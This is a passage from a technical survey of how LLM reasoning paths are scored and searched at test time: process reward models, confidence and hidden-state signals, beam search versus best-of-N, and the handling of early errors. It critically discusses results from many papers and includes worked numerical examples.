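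Two other 2026 papers also favour hidden states over confidence. *Tracing the Traces* measures how the generator's hidden states change as it reasons, and reports that these changes predict correct answers better than confidence calculated from the output. Selecting answers this way used up to 70% fewer tokens than majority voting and was at least as accurate on average. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues argue that confidence is an unreliable sign of a path's quality, and use hidden states to decide which unfinished paths to abandon.

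It is not yet clear how much of the advantage over PRMs comes from the hidden states themselves. TrajSelector was trained on paths generated by Qwen3-8B, as were the probes that Ni and colleagues tested with that generator. The competing PRMs were trained mostly on paths from older models, whose errors may look different. A text-only PRM might close part of the gap if it were trained on the same Qwen3-8B paths.

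## Beam search: what happens when scores steer unfinished paths

Scoring is harder in beam search than in best-of-N because the scorer has less text to evaluate and must rank unfinished paths by where they are likely to lead.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Suppose a generator has to find the remainder of $7^{100}$ after division by 5, and it writes three possible first steps. The scores and chances are invented for illustration:

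| First step | Score | Chance that the generator goes on to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. List the powers: $7^2=49$, $7^3=343$ | 0.95 | 20% |
| B. Note that $7^{100}$ has 85 digits | 0.92 | 10% |
| C. Replace 7 with its remainder, 2, and work with $2^{100}$ | 0.85 | 90% |

All three steps are correct, so a PRM that scores correctness gives C no advantage. A confidence score could also fail to favor C, because a familiar product such as $7^2=49$ is easy to predict. A beam search with room for two paths keeps A and B. If it finishes each once, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Finishing all three would have given 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 93%. Better scoring later can't make up the difference, because the search has already dropped C. Best-of-N would have scored C's path only after it had reached an answer.

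The risk also builds up over a long path. If a search keeps a promising path with a probability of 95% in each round, it still has one after ten independent rounds only 60% of the time. (The real loss is often smaller, since several promising paths may survive and generators sometimes correct themselves.)

A search therefore needs an estimate of $V_t$, the chance of reaching the right answer from the steps so far. Yuxi Xie and colleagues presented an early method in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023). The generator evaluated its own partial paths, and the search dropped those with the worst evaluations. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that PRM-guided beam search beat best-of-N on small budgets and on problems of medium difficulty. Its advantage faded as the budget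 grew, and on easy problems more search could lower accuracy because it found paths that the PRM scored too highly.

### PRM-guided search on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) gives the broadest comparison of PRM-guided search with best-of-N. It tests one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and one PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 sets of mathematics problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME competition. The beam search kept four partial paths and sampled six continuations of each, so the PRM ranked 24 candidates per round.

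They tried three other searches. Greedy search keeps only the best partial path in each round. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial path anywhere in the tree, even if that means going back to an early step. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a promising branch, finishes a path from it, and uses the PRM's score for that path to update its estimate of the branch.

| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens |
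|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 8 paths | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 82 million |

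Beam search generated 2.6 times as much text as best-of-8 and scored 0.8 points lower. The difference is not statistically significant, so the extra computation brought no measurable benefit but probably did no harm. Greedy search with six candidates was the only search that used less computation than best-of-8, and it scored 1.1 points lower.

Even best-of-8 gained little from the PRM. Pass@8 is 8.4 points above majority voting, and best-of-8 with the PRM closed 1.3 points of that gap, or about 15%. Beam search closed about 6%. These small differences depend partly on how Cinquin and colleagues averaged the results. They weighted every problem set equally, although two have only 14 problems each, so one problem in either set moves the overall average by 0.3 points.

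Beam search also did better on some hard problems than the averages suggest. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it solved 14, while best-of-8 and majority voting solved nine each. Pass@8 was 13, so even a perfect selector choosing among eight independent paths would have solved one fewer than beam search. This fits the idea that search helps most when good paths are rare. But 60 problems is a small sample, and on OlympiadBench, another hard set, beam search scored 46.1% compared with 48.4% for best-of-8.

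Monte Carlo tree search solved 15 of the AIME problems. One very low score pulled down its average: 31.7% on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, its average would have been about 0.3 points higher than that of best-of-8, but it used eleven times as many tokens.

### Why higher-scoring steps did not help

If the PRM estimated the chance of success accurately, sampling more candidates for each step and taking the best would steadily improve the result. Raising the number from six to 20 did not do so. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that decides for itself when to stop sampling. It treats each new candidate as having a cost $c$ and continues until the best score so far reaches a threshold $m^*$, defined by

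$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f-m^*)\big]=c,$$

where $f$ is the score of the next candidate. The left side is the average improvement that one more candidate would bring. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $c$ were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.68. Real scores follow no such simple pattern, so the method estimates their distribution from the candidates it has already seen. It reached 70.5% with a fixed cost of 0.05 and 71.4% with a cost that rose during the search, so neither version beat majority voting.

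Pass@8 shows that the generator did write correct answers, which suggests that the PRM could not pick out the steps leading to them. Best-first search failed because it reached a finished path only 53% of the time. The PRM probably gave high scores to short partial paths, so the search kept returning to them.

Cinquin and colleagues then measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the path's final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a path and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, whose training problems the PRM was trained on, than on the other datasets. They conclude that the PRM estimates the value of early steps poorly.

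The falling correlation alone does not prove this. Early in a path, the outcome is still undecided, so even a perfect estimate would correlate less with it. If every possible first step left a 50% chance of success, a perfect PRM would score them all 0.5, and the correlation would be zero. The failure of extra candidates is better evidence against the PRM. The cause hardly matters for a search, which has to prune early paths using whatever information their scores contain.

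These results come from a single PRM, and its training may not have suited the task. The Qwen team trained it on paths for which a language-model judge and sampled continuations identified the same first error. Its scores therefore measure whether a step is correct more than whether it is useful.

### Training a PRM for search

Later work suggests that the training labels make a large difference. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM that tracks whether a path contains an unresolved error. For each step $t$, it predicts two probabilities:

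- the break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step introduces an error into a sound path;
- the repair probability $\beta_t$, that the step resolves an earlier error.

If $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the path was sound before the step, the new probability is

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose a path has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and the next step looks wrong, with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the following step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the score recovers to 0.75. Under the product rule of Zhang and colleagues, which multiplies the probabilities that each step stays sound, the score would be 0.17 and could never rise. A search using that rule could discard a path just after the generator had repaired it.

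The method learns from both step labels and final answers. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many paths labelled only by whether the final answer was right. That label directly trains the last value of $p_t$. Because this value depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities, the label also helps train the probabilities at earlier steps.

They tested the PRM in a beam search that kept four partial paths from Qwen3-1.7B and sampled four, eight or twelve continuations of each. They also ran best-of-N on the same generator. The table brings together their results on MATH-500, where a single path was right 65.8% of the time, and the PRMs' scores for finding errors on ProcessBench. The best-of-N column averages the results for 8 to 128 paths:

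| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | Beam search, 4 | Beam search, 8 | Beam search, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 56.6 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Final-answer label on every step | 37.6 | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Step labels, plus final-answer labels on last steps | 61.5 | 78.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
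| Reasoning state propagation | 65.8 | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

In the top row, the PRM trained on step labels improved on a single path by ten points when it chose among finished paths, but did worse than a single path when it steered the search. All six scorers in the beam search on MATH by Ni and colleagues also did worse than a single path. The PRM trained with the final-answer label copied to every step was much worse at finding errors, yet it did far better in beam search. This would be expected if search needs an estimate of eventual success. But the two PRMs were also trained on different paths, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference.

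Reasoning state propagation was the only method whose accuracy rose each time the search sampled more continuations. With twelve continuations, it matched the best result for best-of-N. Gan and colleagues report that it led Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in beam search by an average of 5.6 points, including results on a second test set based on China's university entrance exam. But the two PRMs started from different language models. The average lead was 3.0 points over the best competitor that started from the same model, Qwen3-4B.

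With eight continuations, the method's beam-search accuracy averaged 72.2% across the two test sets. It fell to 68.9% without the repair probability, to 65.5% when final answers could no longer influence the training of earlier steps, and to 59.7% without final-answer labels. But in practice, little of a step's score carries over to the next. For the median step, raising the previous score by 0.5 would raise the new one by less than 0.05. The part of the model that predicts the break and repair probabilities receives the whole path so far as input, so its predictions may already reflect most earlier errors.

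In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also report successful PRM-guided search. They trained a PRM and a generator together, without step labels. The PRM learned to distinguish steps in successful paths from the generator's current output, while the generator learned from the PRM's scores and from checks of its final answers. On MATH-500 and problems from the AMC competition, best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search with this PRM all beat majority voting, and tree search improved on it the most.

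Two features of this test make it hard to tell how much the search itself contributed. Jin and colleagues chose the final answer by adding up the scores of all paths that reached it, so every method included a weighted vote. They also compared methods by the number of finished paths, although a beam search that tries four continuations at each step generates much more text per finished path.

### Guided by Gut: steering by confidence

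Confidence scores are attractive for search because scoring every step with a PRM takes time and memory. Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, replaced the PRM in diverse verifier tree search with a score from the generator itself. With a budget of 32 paths, their method runs 16 separate subtrees. In each one, it samples two possible next steps and keeps the one with the higher value of

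$$r_t=\lambda_C\,C(s_t)+\lambda_N\,N(s_t).$$

$C(s_t)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in step $s_t$, and $N(s_t)$ is its novelty, the share of its tokens that have not yet appeared in the reasoning. The settings $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_N$ control how much each counts. Novelty counteracts the high confidence of repetitive text. A confidence-weighted vote over the finished paths then decides the answer.

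Before using the method, Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained the generator to be less confident when it was wrong. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a solution with confidence $c$ was

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1+c^4 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 1-10\,c^4 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

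Here $c$ is an average over the last few steps, with later steps counting more. The formula makes sense only if $c$ lies between 0 and 1, as it does in the paper's examples, so a developer would have to convert the log-probabilities first. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 1.66 for a right answer and −5.56 for a wrong one. At 0.5, the rewards are 1.06 and 0.38. If all the solutions to a problem are wrong, the model can't learn anything from a reward based only on correctness, but this reward is still higher for the less confident solutions.

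Training used only 817 problems and took about a day on two graphics processors. But confidence scores usually have the advantage of working with a generator as it is, and the need for training removes that advantage. Training also requires access to the generator's weights.

The main tests used two reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper calls its baseline best-of-N, but the method is majority voting. These are averages over repeated runs:

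| Generator and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, single path | 26.8% | 21.4% | 83.9% | 68.3% |
| 1.5B, majority voting, 64 paths | 57.8% | 36.7% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 1.5B, Guided by Gut, 64 paths | 61.7% | 42.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| 7B, single path | 48.1% | 38.6% | 92.8% | 85.5% |
| 7B, majority voting, 64 paths | 75.5% | 50.0% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| 7B, Guided by Gut, 64 paths | 76.7% | 51.7% | 96.5% | 95.0% |

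Guided by Gut scored higher in every column, by up to 5.5 points with the smaller generator and by less than two points with the larger one. On AIME, a 5.5-point gap amounts to fewer than two problems. The method also halved the memory used to store calculations for the text so far, because it keeps only one of every two candidate steps.

The paper also says that the 1.5-billion-parameter model can match one with 32 billion parameters. That comparison uses the smaller model's best score from several runs on AIME 2024, 66.7%, against 66.9% for a single path from the larger model. The smaller model's average score was 61.7%. On AIME 2025, the averages were 42.2% for the smaller model and 51.8% for the larger one.

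### Confidence against two older PRMs

Ghasemabadi and colleagues compared confidence with PRMs directly, using the same tree search and a different generator, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct:

| Scorer, with 32 paths | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minutes per problem | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 60.0% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8B | 61.7% | 80.7% | 1.6 | 25 GB |
| Guided by Gut | 65.0% | 80.0% | 0.2 | 5 GB |

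With 16 paths, Guided by Gut led the two PRMs by 5.0 and 3.3 points on AMC 2023 and trailed both by at most 0.2 points on the much larger MATH-500. These accuracy results are close to a tie, since AMC 2023 has only 40 problems and a five-point lead is two problems.

The gains in speed and memory are much clearer. Guided by Gut was about eight times faster and used about a fifth of the memory. However, these ratios depend on the size of the generator. A PRM that adds 20 GB greatly increases the memory needed for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but it adds little to the 180 GB the paper reports for one with 70 billion parameters.

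The comparison also leaves out stronger PRMs such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was already available and selected answers better than either of the two it includes in the Qwen team's tests. The paper describes confidence training only for the two DeepSeek models, so it is unclear whether the generator in this comparison received it.

### What made confidence usable

Ghasemabadi and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time and measured the effect on AIME 2024, using the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 32 paths. Majority voting scored 52.2% in this setting:

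| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 54.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 54.9% |
| Confidence reward without the penalty for wrong answers | 54.0% |
| No novelty score | 57.5% |
| Twice the weight on novelty | 51.9% |
| 8 subtrees, 4 candidates per step | 47.0% |
| 4 subtrees, 8 candidates per step | 44.0% |

The penalty for confident mistakes accounts for nearly all of the gain from training. The last two rows suggest that relying too heavily on the score is risky. When the search chose among eight candidates instead of two, the method did almost 15 points worse and fell well below majority voting. The drop could have two causes. Choosing among more candidates gives the search more chances to pick a confident mistake, and using four subtrees leaves only four answers for the final vote, compared with 16 in the full method. The test cannot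 separate these effects.

In one of the paper's examples, the generator has to add 263 and 186, which makes 449. At one step, a candidate with the right sum has a confidence of 0.73 and a candidate with 459 has 0.79, so the search keeps the wrong one. The path recovers two steps later because the generator checks the sum again, and this time the right candidate scores higher. Without that second check, the path would probably have kept the wrong sum.

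Without special training, confidence has done worse in at least one other setting. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, tested three open models that answer questions about images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, they used confidence both to choose among finished paths and to guide a beam search:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mulberry-8B | InternVL2.5-8B |
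|---|---|---|---|
| A single step-by-step path | 38.1% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Best-of-N by confidence | 42.4% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| Beam search by confidence | 39.1% | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| Majority voting | 45.2% | 40.5% | 42.9% |

Beam search was worse than best-of-N for every model, although the margin for InternVL was tiny. For two of the three models, it was also worse than a single path.

### When a guarantee is possible

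*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses theory to help explain when confidence can safely guide a search. It analyses a search that works token by token. For each partial path, the search samples several next tokens and estimates each token's probability from how often it appears. The search then keeps the paths with the highest total log-probability, and an ORM chooses among the finished ones.

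Such a search can retry one token without restarting the whole path. Suppose a problem has one right path of 40 tokens, and the generator picks the right token 80% of the time at each position. A complete sample is then right about once in 7,500 attempts. A beam search only needs the right token to appear and survive the ranking at each position. He and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs to keep the right path grows polynomially with the path's length, whereas the known guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many.

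The proof needs a strong assumption. At every length, the right partial path must be more probable than every wrong one. If $a_i^*$ are the tokens of the right path and $a_i$ those of any competitor, then

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{p(a_i^*)}{p(a_i)}\ \ge\ \kappa$$

must hold for some fixed $\kappa>0$, where each probability depends on the problem and the earlier tokens of that path. In the remainder example, step C would have to be more probable than A and B. Without the assumption, He and colleagues construct a case in which a search with one beam loses the right path at least 75% of the time, however many samples it takes. The theorem therefore tells a developer what follows if the generator's confidence is reliable. It gives no reason to think that it is.

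Even under this assumption, rare tokens can make an ordinary beam search fail. If a bad token has a probability of one in a thousand but appears once among ten samples, its estimated probability is 10%. Several such accidents can push the right path out of the beam. He et al. therefore discard tokens that appear too rarely, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed when the right token is fairly improbable.

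The ORM introduces a separate source of error. If $p$ is the probability that the generator writes the right path in one attempt, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the ORM's mean squared error, the guarantee includes a possible loss of accuracy of

$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}.$$

Further sampling doesn't reduce this term. With $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, it is 0.37 when $p=0.3$ and 2 when $p=0.01$. Accuracy can't fall by more than 1, so the second value provides no guarantee. A version without the ORM avoids this term by returning the most probable finished path, but it relies entirely on the generator's probabilities.

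He and colleagues tested the version with an ORM on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With similar sampling budgets, the filtered beam search got 38.8% right, compared with 37.2% for ordinary beam search, 33.2% for best-of-N and 30.4% for majority voting. Widening the beam from two paths to eight, which took more compute, raised accuracy to 53.6% without the filter and 55.0% with a light one. The strictest filter lowered accuracy to 30.0%, presumably because it also removed useful tokens.

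The conditions favoured beam search. The sampling temperature was 1.3, which makes stray tokens common in ordinary samples, and beam search removes many of them by keeping the most probable paths. Matrix multiplication also nearly meets the theory's assumption, since the rules of arithmetic determine almost every digit. A competition problem, by contrast, can have many reasonable first steps, and the most probable one may not lead to the answer.

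## How an early mistake affects later steps and their scores

One early mistake can make the final answer wrong even if the reasoning in every later step is sound. Such a path is hard to score because the later steps follow logically from the earlier ones but rely on an error, and because the generator may still correct that error.

### One wrong sign

Suppose a generator has to solve $3(x-2)+5=20$. The answer is 7, but the generator gets a sign wrong in step 2 and ends with 3. The table shows what each kind of score should ideally report. The numbers are invented, and confidence here means the average token probability in the step:

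| Step | Follows from the line before? | PRM trained on correctness | PRM that predicts success | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract 5: $3(x-2)=15$ | Yes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Expand: $3x+6=15$ | No | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3. Subtract 6: $3x=9$ | Yes | Low or high | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 4. Divide by 3: $x=3$ | Yes | Low or high | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The PRM trained on correctness could reasonably score steps 3 and 4 as either correct or incorrect, because each step follows validly from the line above it but states something false about the original problem.

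The PRM that predicts success doesn't have this ambiguity. Its score should drop at step 2 and keep dropping, though not quite to zero, because the generator could still substitute 3 back into the equation, get 8 instead of 20, and look for the mistake.

The generator's confidence may dip at the sign, but it can recover even though the path is now wrong, because subtracting 6 and dividing by 3 are routine steps. Averaging confidence over a long path makes the dip even harder to detect.

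### The first-error convention and ProcessBench

Most PRM developers label a path only up to its first mistake, because it can be unclear whether the steps after it are correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a step finds $x=2$ when it should find $x=3$, later steps may apply valid rules to the wrong value, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct.

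The convention makes labels cleaner, but it means a PRM is trained on few or no steps that come after a mistake, so its scores for those steps may not stay low. If it gave steps 3 and 4 of the example 0.9 each, the minimum rule would still reject the path, but the last-step rule would give it 0.9.

ProcessBench tests verifiers on the same convention. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, written by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or accepted every step. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%.

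The annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, published a comparison that includes their own generative PRM. These are some of its results, with the two kinds of accuracy shown for Omni-MATH, the hardest part:

| Verifier | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1, all four parts |
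|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a PRM, scored highest. All the general models in the comparison date from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what a current model could do with the same prompt.

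ProcessBench is stricter than selection requires. A verifier that flags step 3 of the algebra example instead of step 2 gets no credit, although it would reject the path either way in best-of-N. The benchmark's solutions are also fairly short, averaging between five and nine steps, and most of the mistakes come early, so it reveals little about reasoning that runs for dozens of steps and in which the model revises earlier ones.

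### Faulty steps and inherited faults

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) label the steps after a mistake instead of leaving them out. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. They call a step with its own mistake a native error, and a step that is valid in itself but depends on a wrong premise an accumulation error. In the algebra example, step 2 is the premise of step 3, and step 3 is the premise of step 4, so step 2 is a native error and steps 3 and 4 are accumulation errors.

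Their method uses an ordinary language model without further training:

1. For each step, ask the model which earlier steps it depends on.
2. Check the step by itself for mathematical mistakes.
3. Check whether it follows from its premises, with the rest of the path left out.
4. Trace the links between steps, and mark every valid step that depends on a wrong one as an accumulation error.

The first task is fairly easy for large models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B found 98% of the premises and GPT-4o found 94%. Asking about every pair of steps separately took more computation and gave worse results overall, partly because the models also named steps that mattered only indirectly.

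For GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, the table shows how often each model classified a step correctly. The baseline gave the model the whole path up to that step:

| Type of step | Llama-3.1-70B, whole path | Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole path | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
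| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The improvement on native errors is better evidence that removing irrelevant text helps, because much of the larger improvement on accumulation errors comes from the fourth part of the method, which assigns that label automatically once it has found the original mistake. This automatic labeling also means that if the method misses a native error, it misses every error that follows from it.

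Smaller models raised many more false alarms when they saw only the premises instead of the whole path. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% with the whole path to 65.4% with premises only. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with five of its error labels.

They also compared natural mistakes with mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted into correct solutions, adjusting the later steps to match. Given only the premises, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in the GSM8K solutions with inserted mistakes and 65.2% in those with natural ones. This supports Chi and Wang's concern that the inserted errors in their training data may not cover natural ones.

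Premise links could help choose between paths in a way that Mukherjee and colleagues did not test. If a path contains a wrong side calculation that no later step uses, a minimum rule still rejects the path, but a scorer that followed the links back from the answer could ignore the mistake.

### Does an early error lower later confidence?

Kang and colleagues argue that self-certainty can detect mistakes even though it is an average, because an early error lowers confidence in that step and the ones after it. They support this with one illustrated example of two solutions to a quadratic equation. The first solution makes a mistake while factoring, and its later steps get lower self-certainty than those of the second, although they contain no new mistakes. The later steps of the two solutions get similar perplexity scores.

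But the second solution uses the quadratic formula, so the two differ in method as well as correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that self-certainty is higher on digits and mathematical symbols than on words, and the formula may contain more digits and symbols. A fair test would compare the same later steps after a correct line and after a corrupted one.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, tested part of the claim on a much larger scale. They ran five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters over human-labelled ProcessBench solutions and measured how the average entropy changed from each step to the next. The change at a given step separated first errors from correct steps with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, which is close to chance.

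Over whole paths, entropy fell further in correct solutions than in wrong ones and was lower by the end. The two Qwen3 models came closest to the pattern Kang and colleagues describe. On the two hardest sets, these models' wrong solutions began with low entropy, which then stayed flat or rose slightly. With the other three models, entropy also fell in wrong solutions, but less than in correct ones.

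The test is limited evidence about early mistakes for two reasons. The solutions came from other models, so the entropy measures the uncertainty of the model reading a solution, not the model that wrote it. Wei and colleagues also averaged over different problems, and wrong solutions are more common on hard ones, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the problems were before any mistake was made. The same caution about difficulty applies to *ERR+* (2026), which pools paths across a dataset and reports that entropy falls more sharply along correct ones.

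*REWIND* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, using about 10,000 responses to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On 88% of the questions with both kinds of response, the wrong ones had higher entropy on average. This is good evidence that wrong paths tend to have lower confidence, at least for this generator. But comparing group averages is easier than ranking two single paths, and Zhou and colleagues found entropy close to chance at that ranking task with newer reasoning models. The comparison also can't show whether the mistake caused the uncertainty or the uncertainty caused the mistake.

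Where confidence is most informative also counts against a lasting drop in confidence after an early error. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* trained a small network to recognise correct paths, generated by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from their sequence of confidence values alone. When the network received values for only 64 tokens at a time, stretches near the end of a path were generally the most useful. If early mistakes usually lowered confidence from then on, the middle of a path should have been more informative than it was. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities became less well calibrated along the path, with calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

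### Wrong and confident from early on

Some wrong paths show no loss of confidence. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which tests models on hard mathematics and science questions with and without software tools, found that some long wrong paths had low average entropy. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the generator settles on a wrong approach early. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles, and uncertainty builds until the end. To tell the two apart, they calculated five measures of token uncertainty over opening stretches of a path, from 128 to 2,048 tokens long, and trained a simple classifier to predict a wrong answer. If some opening stretch predicts failure better than the whole path, they call the failures committed.

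They tested 23 combinations of model and benchmark, including some with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. All 14 committed cases show an advantage for the opening stretch by definition. The average advantage was 0.013 in PR-AUC, and in most of the 14 cases the margin of error included zero. The classifier also shows when uncertainty is most useful for predicting failure, but it doesn't show that the generator has committed to a line of reasoning.

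If a generator commits to one mistake, it may repeat that mistake in every sample, and majority voting will then select the wrong answer. Thoria and colleagues compared voting with confidence on graduate-level science questions, using three models and 15 paths per question. Agreement among the paths predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the uncertainty of a single path. Agreement was the better signal even for Gemma 4 31B, which did commit to mistakes in this way. Using both signals raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but with only 198 questions, these gains could be due to chance.

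### Paths that err and recover

Suppose the generator adds a fifth step to the algebra solution, in which it substitutes 3 into the equation, gets 8, notices the sign error and corrects the answer to 7. If a PRM gives that step 0.95, the last-step rule scores the path 0.95. The minimum rule still scores it 0.03, the score of its weakest step, so it would choose a wrong path whose weakest step scored 0.5 over this one.

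Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how PRMs handle such paths. They collected solutions with right answers, some free of mistakes and others with a mistake that the generator later corrected, and counted how often each PRM accepted them:

| PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistake | Best-of-64 on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 77.6% |
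| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 75.4% |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 79% | 27% | 77.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter generator that Yang and colleagues had trained to reason at length. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM rejected most of the corrected paths, yet it did as well as the Qwen PRM at choosing answers. Best-of-N depends only on how the paths rank, so a PRM that scores all long paths too low can still pick a good one.

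Yang and colleagues then trained a PRM with labels that continue past the first mistake. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. A reasoning model applied these rules to about 1.7 million training samples. The resulting PRM reached 81.6% in the best-of-64 test. On AIME 2024 it solved eight of 30 problems, the same number as the *Math-Shepherd* PRM.

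When steps are labelled using sampled continuations, a wrong step can still get a good label if the completer, the model that writes the continuations, corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find successful continuations that depended on such a correction and removes them before calculating the label. The labels also depend on which completer is used. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two completers, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower on longer solutions.

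Gan and colleagues, whose PRM includes a repair probability, tested Best-of-N on MATH-500 with a generator that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. A single path was right 51.6% of the time. Best-of-N was right 46.0% of the time with a PRM trained only on PRM800K step labels, and 62.4% with a PRM trained only on final answers. The first PRM may have done worse because its training labels stop at the first error. The long paths also differ in other ways from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, and the test does not separate these possible causes.

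Another remedy is to give the PRM the later steps as well. GPRM evaluates each step using the rest of the path, so it can account for whether a strange step turns out to be useful. In an analysis by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, a version without the later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, and adding them reduced this to 15.7%. The approach suits best-of-N, where every path is already complete. In a beam search, the generator would first have to finish each candidate. Jia and colleagues instead suggest removing whatever the generator has retracted and evaluating only the argument that remains.

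However, a scorer should not reward every sign of self-checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models re-examine an answer, they mostly confirm it and rarely correct it. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and fake corrections. It found that refusals and fake corrections were more common than true corrections in the alternative solutions a model writes after its first.

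### False alarms on long paths

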